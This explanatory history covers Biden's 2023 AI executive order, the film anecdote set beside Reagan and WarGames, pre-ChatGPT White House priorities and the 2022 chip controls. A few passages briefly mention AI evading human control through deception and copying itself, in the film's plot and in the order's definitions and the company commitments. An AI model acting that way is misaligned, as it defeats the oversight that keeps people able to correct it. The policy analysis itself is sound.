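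Drezner also suspects that deepfakes had more effect on Biden, and the film more effect on Reed. He calls this speculative, but the part about deepfakes has good support. Biden raised the subject himself when he signed the order. Kilander quotes him as saying of a fake video of himself, "When the hell did I say that?" Reed later said on the Sidecar podcast that deepfakes were what had frightened Biden. The only evidence that the film affected the president is Reed's remark to the AP.

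### What the dates allow

Hagy and Jones note that the film opened in the United States on 12 July 2023. By then the White House had taken most of the steps that led to the order.

| Step | Date in 2023 | Could the film have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT demonstration in the Oval Office | Late March or early April | No. The film opened more than three months later. |
| Meeting with the four company heads | 4 May | No. The film opened ten weeks later. |
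| Officials tell CNN to expect executive orders on AI | 20 June | No. The film opened three weeks later. |
| Voluntary commitments, and official word that an order was in development | 21 July | No. Officials had described both plans a month earlier. |
| Drafting of the order | Summer and autumn | It could have affected details or emphasis. |
| Biden's final review | 26 October | It could have affected his questions. |

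Biden seems to have first hinted publicly at the order on 21 July, when he promised more executive action on AI "in the weeks ahead" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The White House also issued a fact sheet that day, announcing in its heading that the administration was developing an executive order, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported this at once. Only one weekend fell between the film's release and that announcement.

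Presidents can sometimes see a film before the public does, so Biden could have seen this one before its release date. But for the film to have prompted the demonstration or the May meeting, somebody would have had to show it to him months early, and nobody has suggested that this happened.

Reed gave no date for the screening, which could have been on any of the sixteen weekends between the film's release and the order's signing. The date matters because the staff still had months of drafting ahead in August, but by mid-October they were probably settling the last disputes, and a film would have had much less to influence.

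The film's most likely effect was on Biden's attention, though this is an inference. After watching an AI sink a submarine, he may have asked harder questions about loss of control, and his aides may have found it easier to keep provisions about it in the order. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" does resemble the film. One of its examples is a model that evades human control through deception, which is a fair description of the Entity, the film's AI.

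The resemblance is weak evidence that the film influenced the order, though. The July commitments already covered tests for models that copy themselves, and officials had begun work on the commitments before the film opened. The order's drafters could easily have written the same definition even if Biden had not seen the film.

### Reagan and WarGames

A much better documented case of a film influencing a president's computer policy involves Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* (1983). In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) without realizing what it is and nearly starts a nuclear war. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, a 2016 New York Times article by the journalist Fred Kaplan, is the best short account of the film's influence. It draws on interviews with participants and documents from Reagan's presidential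 library.

Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot at length while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

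Vessey told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies across the government. Fifteen months after asking it, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

Other evidence supports this account. The Reagan Library's list of films the president saw shows that he watched *War Games* at Camp David on 4 June. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was at the screening and described it in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. He remembers that Nancy Reagan broke the silence at the end by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president may therefore have taken his famous question from his wife.

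Weinberg also says it is "just not true" that films shaped Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, because Reagan had formed those views long before. As a former aide, Weinberg has some reason to defend Reagan against the charge that he based policy on movies. But his denial doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is about computer security, and Weinberg agrees that Reagan brought the film up with the congressmen afterwards.

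Even in this case, the film only prompted the question. Specialists inside the government had already worried about the problem for more than a decade. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written about the security risks of networks in 1967, and the screenwriters asked him whether their plot was plausible. Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD's real computer, told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends.

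Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and became the directive's main author, was a friend of Ware's and a former National Security Agency analyst. He knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States. The directive put the agency in charge of securing the nation's computers, including private ones. Congress then overrode it with a law sponsored by Representative Jack Brooks, who objected to giving an intelligence agency that role at home.

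The directive itself contains no hint of this. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) opens with advances in microelectronics and the growth of telecommunications. Officials don't usually cite films in presidential directives, so *Dead Reckoning* could have influenced Biden's order even though the order doesn't mention it. Any evidence of influence would be in what people said and wrote between the screening and the signing.

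The evidence for *WarGames* includes a date, a question Reagan asked in front of a roomful of people, an official who had to find the answer, and a series of memos that led to a directive. A comparable case for *Dead Reckoning* would require evidence that, for example, Biden asked an adviser whether an AI could deceive a submarine crew and the answer changed a draft. Reed did not describe any evidence of this kind.

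The two presidents also saw the films at different stages. Reagan asked his question before his White House had a policy on the subject, and the specialists with a policy in mind had never got his attention. By July 2023 Biden had been questioning scientists and company heads about AI for months, so he didn't need a film to connect him with experts.

### Why Reed told it, and who used it

It is unclear from the AP story whether Reed brought up the film himself or was asked about it, and any account of his motives is guesswork. The simplest guess is that he wanted to show an 80-year-old president as curious and engaged, which fits the rest of what he told the AP. Mentioning a film also lets an official raise the danger of losing control of AI with less risk of sounding alarmist.

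If Reed told the story to make Biden look good, it partly backfired. That makes it slightly more likely that the screening happened, since a press aide inventing a story to promote a serious policy would probably have chosen a more dignified one. It doesn't make it any more likely that the film affected the order.

Critics found the anecdote useful because it seemed to confirm what they already believed. Chai complained that Biden was letting action movies "dictate real-world policy". Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-free-market think tank, told Millard that she didn't understand why people thought of such films. She thought they lacked other examples to replace "that 'Terminator' feeling".

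Adam Thierer made a broader version of this charge in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, writing that worst-case scenarios from dystopian books and films had driven most of the debate about AI policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, objected in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that this was a derisive way to describe people's concerns. The Camp David story was probably unwelcome to people with his view, because it made a worry they held for technical reasons seem to come from films.

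Friendly writers mostly treated the story as a joke. The A.V. Club imagined what Biden might achieve if Cruise made films about climate change, gerrymandering and health care costs. Some people in technology policy, however, defend science fiction seriously. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the 1983 film as a starting point for discussing subjects such as AI and autonomous weapons. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that a Hollywood movie had raised the alarm more effectively than Ware's years of warnings.

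The critics' complaint would also have applied to Reagan, who did raise a question from a film at a meeting on arms control. He asked someone who could find out whether the danger was real, and it was. A policy that begins with a film can still be sound if experts check it. Biden's aides had begun consulting experts before *Dead Reckoning* opened, so the quality of the experts' advice is a better test of the order than what the president watched at Camp David.

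## Why do officials say the White House did not act before ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT 22 months into Biden's term. By then, his White House had published principles for automated systems and restricted chip exports to China, but it had no domestic policy on catastrophic risk from AI. Former officials have since mentioned several possible reasons, mostly while discussing other subjects. Ben Buchanan was looking back on his time in government, Tim Wu was describing Bruce Reed to a reporter, and Alondra Nelson was explaining how her office wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. None of them was defending a decision not to address catastrophic risk, and the White House may never have made such a decision.

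Three claims are easy to confuse: that nobody could have known about the danger, that officials knew but couldn't act, and that other harms mattered more. The evidence fits the third best, although it shows what officials worked on much more clearly than what they considered and rejected.

### What Buchanan and Wu remember

Buchanan gave his explanation in a late 2025 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said he arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses that he believed were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone". The two he named were that AI would be important for national security and that computing power would be central to its development. People could reasonably infer both then, he said, but nobody had proved them "in any meaningful way".

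Neither hypothesis is about catastrophic risk, and an official could accept both and conclude that the United States should build AI faster. Buchanan's remark explains why it was hard to interest colleagues in AI as a strategic technology. It applies to catastrophic risk only indirectly, in that colleagues who doubted AI would become much more powerful had little reason to worry about what a much more powerful system might do.

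Buchanan also said that the world was then focused on Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and that not many people cared about AI. He said this to praise his superiors rather than as an excuse. Despite those crises, he said, Jake Sullivan and the senior White House staff "heard us out".

The crises did take up much of Sullivan's time. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, described AI as a relatively small part of Sullivan's work for most of his four years in office. But the crises continued after ChatGPT appeared. The war in Ukraine went on through 2023, and a new war began in the Middle East about three weeks before Biden signed the order. The crises can explain why AI got little attention in 2022, but not why it got so much more a year later.

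Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who worked on competition policy in the White House, recalled in *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* that at their first meeting, in early 2021, Reed wrote a list of tech policy problems for them to work on. The list included platform accountability, antitrust and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), with AI as the last item.

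Wu told this story in 2023, when Reed was running the administration's AI strategy. It is weak evidence of Reed's priorities, because he was writing for an antitrust expert and had reason to put antitrust near the top, and people don't always list things in order of importance. It also isn't clear what he meant by AI. In early 2021 he could easily have meant facial recognition or the software that chooses what people see on social media. Still, AI was on the card, so Reed had at least thought of it as a policy problem nearly two years before ChatGPT.

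### The privacy bill

In the summer of 2022, Congress seemed close to passing the first comprehensive federal privacy law. According to the same profile, Republicans insisted that it override state laws, including the California privacy law that Reed had helped write in 2018. Some Democrats, including then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, didn't want to give up California's law for a federal one that might be much weaker. The White House needed congressional leaders' support for other priorities and chose not to press them on the bill. It had failed by the end of the year.

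Wu remembers Reed saying that a basic privacy law "should be like pushing on an open door". Wu also called Congress "the world's greatest football-snatcher-awayer", and said Reed gave up once it was clear that Congress wouldn't cooperate.

The profile concludes that the bill's failure cemented the idea that Congress couldn't keep up with the internet, which moved technology policy toward the White House. That is the journalist's interpretation, and neither Reed nor Wu offers the failed bill as a reason for inaction on AI. It would be a poor reason, because the bill concerned personal data and failed only a few months before the White House began to speed up its work on AI. If officials did conclude that Congress couldn't keep up, that was a reason to act sooner on their own authority. The bill's failure better explains why Biden used an executive order in 2023.

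Sullivan told Labenz that Congress tends to act on complex subjects only after "real world impacts". He gave the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, as an example. He thought this pattern was "not great", because it leaves the government trying to catch up. His theory is plausible, but it is about Congress, and the White House took its main steps in 2023 without new legislation.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

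The administration's main domestic statement on AI before ChatGPT was the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which OSTP released eight weeks earlier, on 4 October 2022. It had no legal force, but when it came out, Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* called it probably the "signature document" of Biden's approach to regulating algorithms.

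The work began in public a year earlier, on 8 October 2021, when Nelson and Eric Lander, then head of OSTP, published an article in WIRED calling for a bill of rights for a world run partly by AI. Nelson described what followed to Caroline Green of the University of Oxford in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026). The WIRED article ended with a White House email address, and fewer people wrote in than her team expected, though she suspects the spam filter caught some of them. OSTP held online discussions on topics such as privacy and health care. Everyone on the team also kept two hours free each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including company staff, academics, rabbis and high school students.

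Nelson says this went on for "not quite a year before we had a draft document". According to the profile of Reed, the draft then took months to get through White House approval and came out "after much delay". The two accounts can't both be exactly right, because only 361 days passed between the WIRED article and the release. Either the team had a draft earlier than Nelson remembers, or it kept consulting people while other offices reviewed the text. Nobody has said exactly how long the review took.

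The finished document has five principles, which the White House addressed directly to the public:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- Algorithms should not discriminate.
- People should have control over how others use their data.
- People should know when an automated system is involved in a decision about them, and why it produced the result it did.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a human who can fix a problem.

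Nelson's examples are decisions about a mortgage, a job or medical care. She compares having no way to appeal such a decision to being stuck in an automated telephone menu, where the caller keeps pressing zero and nobody answers. By her own account, people in AI policy had already said everything in the principles, but it was new for the White House to say it.

Catastrophic risk does not appear in the foreword or the five principles. The examples under the safety principle are of smaller harms. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction model that performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. Stalkers tracked people with devices meant for finding lost keys. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and drivers lost bonuses because the system penalized them when other cars cut them off.

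The document's scope also suggests a focus on such cases. It covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. That test fits a system that decides who gets a loan much more naturally than one that could cause a disaster, although a disaster would affect those things too.

*Summary of the AI Bill of Rights and Policy Implications*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about human extinction from AI, suggests that OSTP probably left text generators like GPT off the document's list of example systems on purpose. The post notes that the document's general definition of an automated system seems broad enough to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that OSTP spent a year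 consulting people about their experiences with automated systems, and in 2021 and 2022 far more of them had encountered hiring algorithms than large language models.

The Blueprint prepared the White House for 2023 better than its examples suggest. OSTP wanted developers to test systems before release, look for unsafe outcomes "beyond the intended use", give independent evaluators access and accept that some systems shouldn't be used at all. The companies' July 2023 promises to test their models included some of the same measures. OSTP had a reasonable outline of safety testing nine months earlier but hadn't applied it to weapons or loss of control.

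OSTP also warned in the Blueprint that apps for making fake nude pictures had spread "at an alarming rate", 20 months before Prabhakar stressed the same harm.

### How Nelson explains its focus

Nelson's explanation in office was that she wanted to stop harms that algorithms were already causing. Her speech at the launch, *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022), described parents whom police had jailed because facial recognition software misidentified them, and patients who missed out on organ transplants because of a biased algorithm.

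Seven months later, after leaving the White House, she described the background in Stening (2023), *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work*. She said the administration took office with an agenda to hold big technology companies accountable. Its worries included misinformation, social media's effect on young people's mental health, and facial recognition surveillance, all of which involved AI. Discrimination and surveillance were "very much front of mind" when the consultation began. She called the project a bill of rights to make the point that new technology doesn't cancel people's existing rights.

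By 2025 Nelson was putting more weight on the pandemic. In Reimagining the Internet's *Alondra Nelson, Biden's Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*, she recalled a memo that Ron Klain, Biden's first chief of staff, sent to incoming staff. She remembers it being about four crises, and mentioned the pandemic, the economy, race and concerns about trust. Many Americans distrusted experts and were asking why vaccines had arrived so quickly and why some communities were dying at higher rates. She concluded that OSTP could no longer make policy with experts alone, and she says the Blueprint "comes out of this posture".

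These accounts are compatible, because her 2023 interview mainly explains the Blueprint's subject, while the later ones mainly explain why she consulted so many people and wrote in plain English. They also complicate the idea that Covid pushed AI aside, since the pandemic influenced the kind of AI policy that OSTP staff produced. A policymaker who starts from the public's distrust will look for harms that the public recognizes.

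Nelson has been open about her doubts on catastrophic risk. She told Stening that "the jury is still out on superintelligence" and that it wasn't clear what the word meant. She was "not terribly compelled" by arguments that people couldn't understand or control the technology. She told Green that technical work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is too narrow. She calls it "thin alignment" and would prefer a broader discussion, long before release, of how people will use a system. Her example is chatbots that had presumably passed some safety tests before lonely teenagers used them as companions, sometimes with fatal results. She also blamed scientists and companies for releasing a product and then announcing that it might kill everyone, which she thinks increased public distrust.

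In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Nelson (2025) rejects the belief that AI moves too fast for government, a standard excuse for inaction. She writes that some companies deliberately keep ahead of the rules, as ride-hailing firms did when they entered cities without following taxi regulations. She recommends applying existing law first, then adding new rules where AI really is different and revising them often.

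Nelson's argument works better for discrimination than for catastrophic risk. Civil rights law already applies to an employer whose software rejects women, but in 2021 no comparable law required a company to check whether its next model could help someone make a pathogen. Her argument is therefore a stronger defense of what OSTP did than of what it left out.

### The early warnings

Buchanan calls the 2020 scaling laws paper probably the strongest technical signal of the period. Researchers at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, found that a language model's errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, training data and compute. A company could therefore estimate, before paying to build a far larger model, how much better it would be at predicting text.

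GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, followed in May 2020, during the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Buchanan saw it as further evidence that large investments in AI would produce more capable systems. He said the paper and the model were enough to give him "and others heading to the Biden administration" conviction about compute.

Another warning came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018 and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. In its final report, about six weeks after Biden's inauguration, the commission said the United States wasn't ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, went to work in Biden's White House that year. The commissioners were mainly concerned with China, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies,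 so an official who followed their advice would have treated AI as urgent but might not have worried about losing control of it.

Sullivan told Labenz that demonstrations of AI "going back years now to early in my time" as national security adviser had made an impression on him. He said a description of a language model is easy to understand, but seeing one work has a different effect. He didn't date the demonstrations. ChatGPT came out almost halfway through his term, so "early" most naturally means before its release, but he was speaking in 2025, so "years" could also refer to early 2023. Nobody else has described these sessions. If they took place in 2021 or 2022, Sullivan saw what the technology could do while the public was still mostly unaware of it.

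### Could they have known, and could they have acted?

The evidence that AI would improve quickly was public, and people inside the White House believed it, so the claim that nobody could have known is too strong. Buchanan's memory is reliable on this point because a dated record supports it. In the summer of 2020, he argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that the government should worry less about data and more about computing power. He also admits that when he took up AI, around 2014, he just found it intriguing and didn't know where it was heading, which makes it less likely that he invented his later foresight.

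A weaker version of the claim is fair. The scaling curve predicted how well a model would guess the next piece of text, but nobody could tell from it what year a model would be able to help build a weapon. GPT-3 often wrote nonsense. An official who warned the president about AI-designed pandemics in 2021 would have been asking him to act on a forecast, with no dangerous model to show him.

Buchanan said in 2025 that his hypotheses "have come true", which makes the 2021 evidence look more conclusive than it was. People also tend to remember the forecasts that worked out. Someone else in the same building was surely just as confident about a technology that went nowhere, and a senior official had to choose between them without knowing whose forecast would prove right.

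If officials did know before ChatGPT, they were able to act. Biden had the legal authority to use the Defense Production Act in 2021, just as he did in 2023. The White House could also act on a forecast about AI, since Buchanan's group got the chip controls through before ChatGPT. He offers those controls as proof that the administration moved early.

There were practical difficulties, though. Buchanan remembers a colleague telling him that he had worked out the theory, "but what we're doing here is practice". Agencies were short of people who understood AI, and he estimates that the government hired more than a thousand in 2023 and 2024 to fix this. A reporting rule would also have covered little at first. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 1/300 of the general threshold that Biden later set. Without public alarm, companies also had less reason to make promises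 to the White House.

Those difficulties would have made an early policy modest, but they wouldn't have prevented the White House from hiring specialists, asking companies privately about their plans or paying for research on how to test models. Buchanan and Wu describe delays to chip controls and a privacy bill. A 2021 memo proposing a policy on catastrophic risk, with a superior's written refusal, would be much better evidence that officials knew about the danger and couldn't act.

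The claim that other harms mattered more has the best support because it rests on what officials produced at the time. OSTP spent a year on discrimination, privacy and unreliable software, and Nelson gave much the same reasons at the launch as she has given since. She also has little to gain from this explanation, because since 2023 it would have been more flattering to say that she had foreseen the dangers of frontier AI.

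But the claim can mean either that officials compared catastrophic risk with discrimination and chose to focus on discrimination, or that catastrophic risk never came up. Nelson's recorded doubts about superintelligence date from May 2023, four days after the heads of the AI companies visited the White House. Those doubts probably reflect what she already thought, but they don't show that she or anyone else considered catastrophic risk while writing the Blueprint.

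There was a good case for her priorities. Police had already arrested the wrong people, and a government that ignored those arrests to prepare for a hypothetical AI system would have been hard to defend. The case against them is that protection from a rare disaster has to be ready before there is evidence from the disaster itself. Officials who took office during a pandemic had particular reason to know this. The White House could also have done both, since having a few specialists study dangerous models would hardly have slowed the Blueprint.

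The most likely explanation is how the White House was organized, though this is an inference. In 2021 and 2022, one White House group, around Nelson, thought about AI as a threat to people's rights, while another, including Buchanan, thought about it as a source of national power. A model that might escape its developer's control or help a stranger build a weapon was a problem for both groups, but neither was responsible for dealing with it.

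## Were the 2022 chip controls already a frontier AI policy?

Buchanan can fairly say that the White House was paying attention to frontier AI before ChatGPT made it famous. The Commerce Department imposed the chip controls on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot. Sellers then needed a license for the restricted chips and equipment, and the department would usually refuse it. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that officials had finished some of the biggest actions "before the whole world woke up", and said they could truthfully tell people so when others started asking about AI.

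Records from 2022 support much of the view that the chip controls were already a frontier AI policy. The controls affected who could train the most capable models, and several of the officials behind them intended this. But the controls required nothing of American AI companies, and officials didn't present them as a way to make AI safer.

### From compute to chips

Buchanan's group reasoned from the scaling laws that the country with the most compute would probably have the best models. Compute also looked easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Researchers publish their algorithms and anyone can copy data, but an advanced chip is a physical object that very few companies can make. In the interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a member of the group, told Jordan Schneider that the United States and its partners, mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan,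 dominate the chip supply chain. Together they could limit China's AI by limiting its access to chips.

*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the controls as a sequence in which the administration blocked the chips, then the software and machinery for making chips, and finally the components China would need to build the machinery itself. For the chips, the Commerce Department used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods foreign companies make with American technology. Without it, a Chinese buyer could have ordered the same chips from a factory in Taiwan.

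Buchanan says the push came from a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021: Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. In the WIRED article *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, several former officials singled out Chhabra's determination and bureaucratic skill. Sullivan, who had set up a new White House directorate for technology and national security, gave the group "a lot of rope", in Buchanan's words. They still needed more than a year to get the policy through the other agencies. Buchanan found that slow but partly reasonable, since the government was about to cut a huge country off from an important technology.

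The controls are separate from the CHIPS Act, an August 2022 law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking and research. Buchanan calls that law a supply chain policy, which people could support without believing in very powerful AI.

### What officials said in 2022

On 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022) set out the principle behind the controls in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for foundational ones "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". His examples were advanced logic and memory chips. Later interviewers, including The Wire China's, have quoted the line without these examples, which makes it sound like a doctrine for technology in general.

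He mentioned AI as one of three computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum systems, and ranked biotechnology and clean energy as equally important fields. He spoke of scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization but named no particular military use of AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, gave more specific reasons three weeks later in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The assistant secretary in charge then explained them to companies in a briefing on 13 October, published as *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022).

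| Use or danger | Sullivan's speech | Reasons given in the rule | Kendler's briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing nuclear weapons and missiles | No | Yes, including hypersonic missiles and models of nuclear explosions | Only as a purpose of older controls |
| Military decisions, planning and logistics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic warfare and signals intelligence | No, only "intelligence capabilities" in general | Yes | Yes |
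| Codebreaking | No | No | No |
| Surveillance | Only a remark about rivals using American technology against their own people | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | No | No | Yes |
| Advanced AI | One computing technology among several | A tool for China's armed forces and for surveillance | The example that "clearly illustrates" the concern |
| AI that escapes human control | No | No | No |

Buchanan remembers that officials justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling", the mathematics of making and breaking codes. He is right about nuclear weapons, but codebreaking doesn't appear in any of these three explanations. The closest they come is signals intelligence. He may have been thinking of discussions inside the government.

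The nuclear concern predated the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited its 2015 finding that a Chinese military university had used American parts in its Tianhe supercomputers, which American officials believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

Officials mentioned AI openly, but as something that the Chinese army and police would use. One company asked Kendler how her office had defined AI. She replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence".

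Those parameters reveal more than the official reasons. By Kendler's account, the controls covered a chip if it could both perform 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Developers can train neural networks with 16-bit numbers, and for a large model they need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Physicists who simulate nuclear explosions generally need 64-bit numbers, and the rule had a separate limit for supercomputers at that precision. The chip limits therefore suit AI training better than weapons simulation, which is good evidence from the time that AI mattered more to the drafters than their list of weapons suggests.

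Outside analysts immediately saw the chip controls as AI policy. CSIS titled its October 2022 analysis *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. On 27 October, Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules would largely deprive China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale.

Officials made the connection explicit when they tightened the controls a year later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they explained that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design and use weapons and surveillance systems. They were still worried about what China would do with the models, and didn't discuss a developer losing control of one.

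### Did the controls depend on expecting AGI?

Accounts from after 2022 give AI a larger role. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, as saying that "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Former officials told WIRED, in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, that key people in the administration thought AI was nearing a point where it could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some of them had a self-improving system in mind.

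A summary of a press interview with Sullivan, *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, adds that in 2022 he organized a Situation Room exercise on an AI race with China. The scenarios included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified and the summary is second-hand, so this is weak evidence. If it is accurate, senior officials were discussing AGI before ChatGPT came out, though as part of a contest with China.

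Sullivan's explanation has moved in the same direction. In the summer of 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use against the United States. He said generative AI later changed officials' view of what to restrict. In early 2026 he told The Wire China that "even in 2022" officials "had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". The two accounts are compatible, but the second is more flattering and goes well beyond his 2022 speech. The chip parameters do give it some support.

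Buchanan argues that the question matters less than it seems, because the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". The weapons uses were real, he says, and justified the controls before anyone considered very powerful AI. This approach is sensible under uncertainty, because a policy that is right under several forecasts is safer than one that depends on only one.

His argument justifies some controls better than it justifies controls this broad. China exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, long before such chips existed, so withholding them could slow improvements to its arsenal but not do much more. That is a small benefit for giving up a large commercial market and risking retaliation. If AI is about to transform military power, the lost market and the risk of retaliation are much easier to accept. The Brookings article relies on this point when it argues that the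 United States may be right to loosen the controls if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, isn't close. Sullivan's remark about generative AI also suggests that officials' expectations of AI affected how much they restricted.

### Staying ahead and making AI safe

Under the October 2022 controls, an American company could still train any model it liked, skip the safety tests and release it to everyone. If that model could help someone make a pathogen, it would be as dangerous as a Chinese model that could do the same. A government that wants AI to be safe, and not only to stay ahead of China, therefore has to care about what models can do and whether their developers have checked, as well as who has the best ones.

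The controls may still have helped with safety indirectly. They limited the number of companies able to train frontier models, and it is easier to agree on precautions with a few developers than with dozens. They also got White House staff used to thinking about AI in terms of compute. In 2023 Buchanan moved to the chief of staff's office as it was preparing Biden's order. The order's compute threshold looks very much like his group's idea applied to American companies, though neither he nor Reed has confirmed the connection.

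Controls like these can also make safety harder, because a government that sees AI as a race has less reason to slow its own companies down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that an early interest, around 2021 and 2022, in preventing misuse of advanced AI in general turned into a focus on China. The public documents from 2022 clearly show the focus on China but contain little trace of the earlier interest.

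Sullivan tried to combine the chip controls with cooperation on AI safety. His team opened talks with Beijing about AI risk, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told The Wire China that this agreement was "the lowest of low hanging fruit" and still took a year to negotiate. So the chip controls didn't rule out cooperation, but there was very little of it.

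When Sullivan presented the national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, he called it the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI's power and managing its risks in national security. By that description, the 2022 chip controls were not such a strategy.

### What they would do differently

Buchanan and Sullivan both admit mistakes, the clearest being the choice of chip parameters in the 2022 rule. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could slow those connections and keep selling nearly the same computing power to China. Sullivan conceded in his own ChinaTalk interview that the connection speed test "didn't make sense" (Schneider, *Jake Sullivan*).

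The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the fix a year later. Officials dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, or computing performance relative to chip size. The new limit made it harder to evade the rule by selling several smaller chips instead of one large one. Buchanan wishes they had used performance density from the start.

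He also regrets that the administration didn't restrict high-bandwidth memory until about two years after the first controls. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Without it, much of an AI chip's capacity goes unused.

The two men disagree most about chipmaking equipment. In 2022 the administration restricted American machines but negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments over theirs. It could instead have applied the foreign direct product rule to equipment as well, barring any foreign company that used American technology from selling equipment to China. Buchanan would have liked earlier and more aggressive action on equipment.

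The Dutch and Japanese restrictions took time to negotiate and didn't take effect until the second half of 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security had defended acting quickly by pointing out that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. The wait for the Dutch and Japanese rules gave those buyers a similar opportunity. According to Schneider, exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began.

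Sullivan accepts that China got more equipment as a result, and says he sometimes wonders about the alternative. But he told Schneider that he thinks, though he can't prove it, that coercing allies does real long-term harm because they begin to protect themselves from the United States as well as from China.

Views in late 2022 were more favorable to the timing of the controls. According to the NZ Herald, officials told reporters in October 2022 that some allies wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation, so Washington had done the hard work for them. Two months later, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got the timing right despite some flaws.

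Buchanan also regrets how enforcement was handled. He thinks the best objection to the controls was that the government couldn't enforce them, though he says he never heard anyone make it. The Bureau is "chronically underfunded", and Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries abroad. Officials didn't generally require licenses for sales to those subsidiaries until the 2023 changes. Buchanan doesn't think these problems were a reason to do nothing, but he would have built up enforcement much more. Sullivan was more guarded. He mentioned that companies had allowed stockpiling "despite government agreements" and said he would rather discuss it another time, "maybe over a drink".

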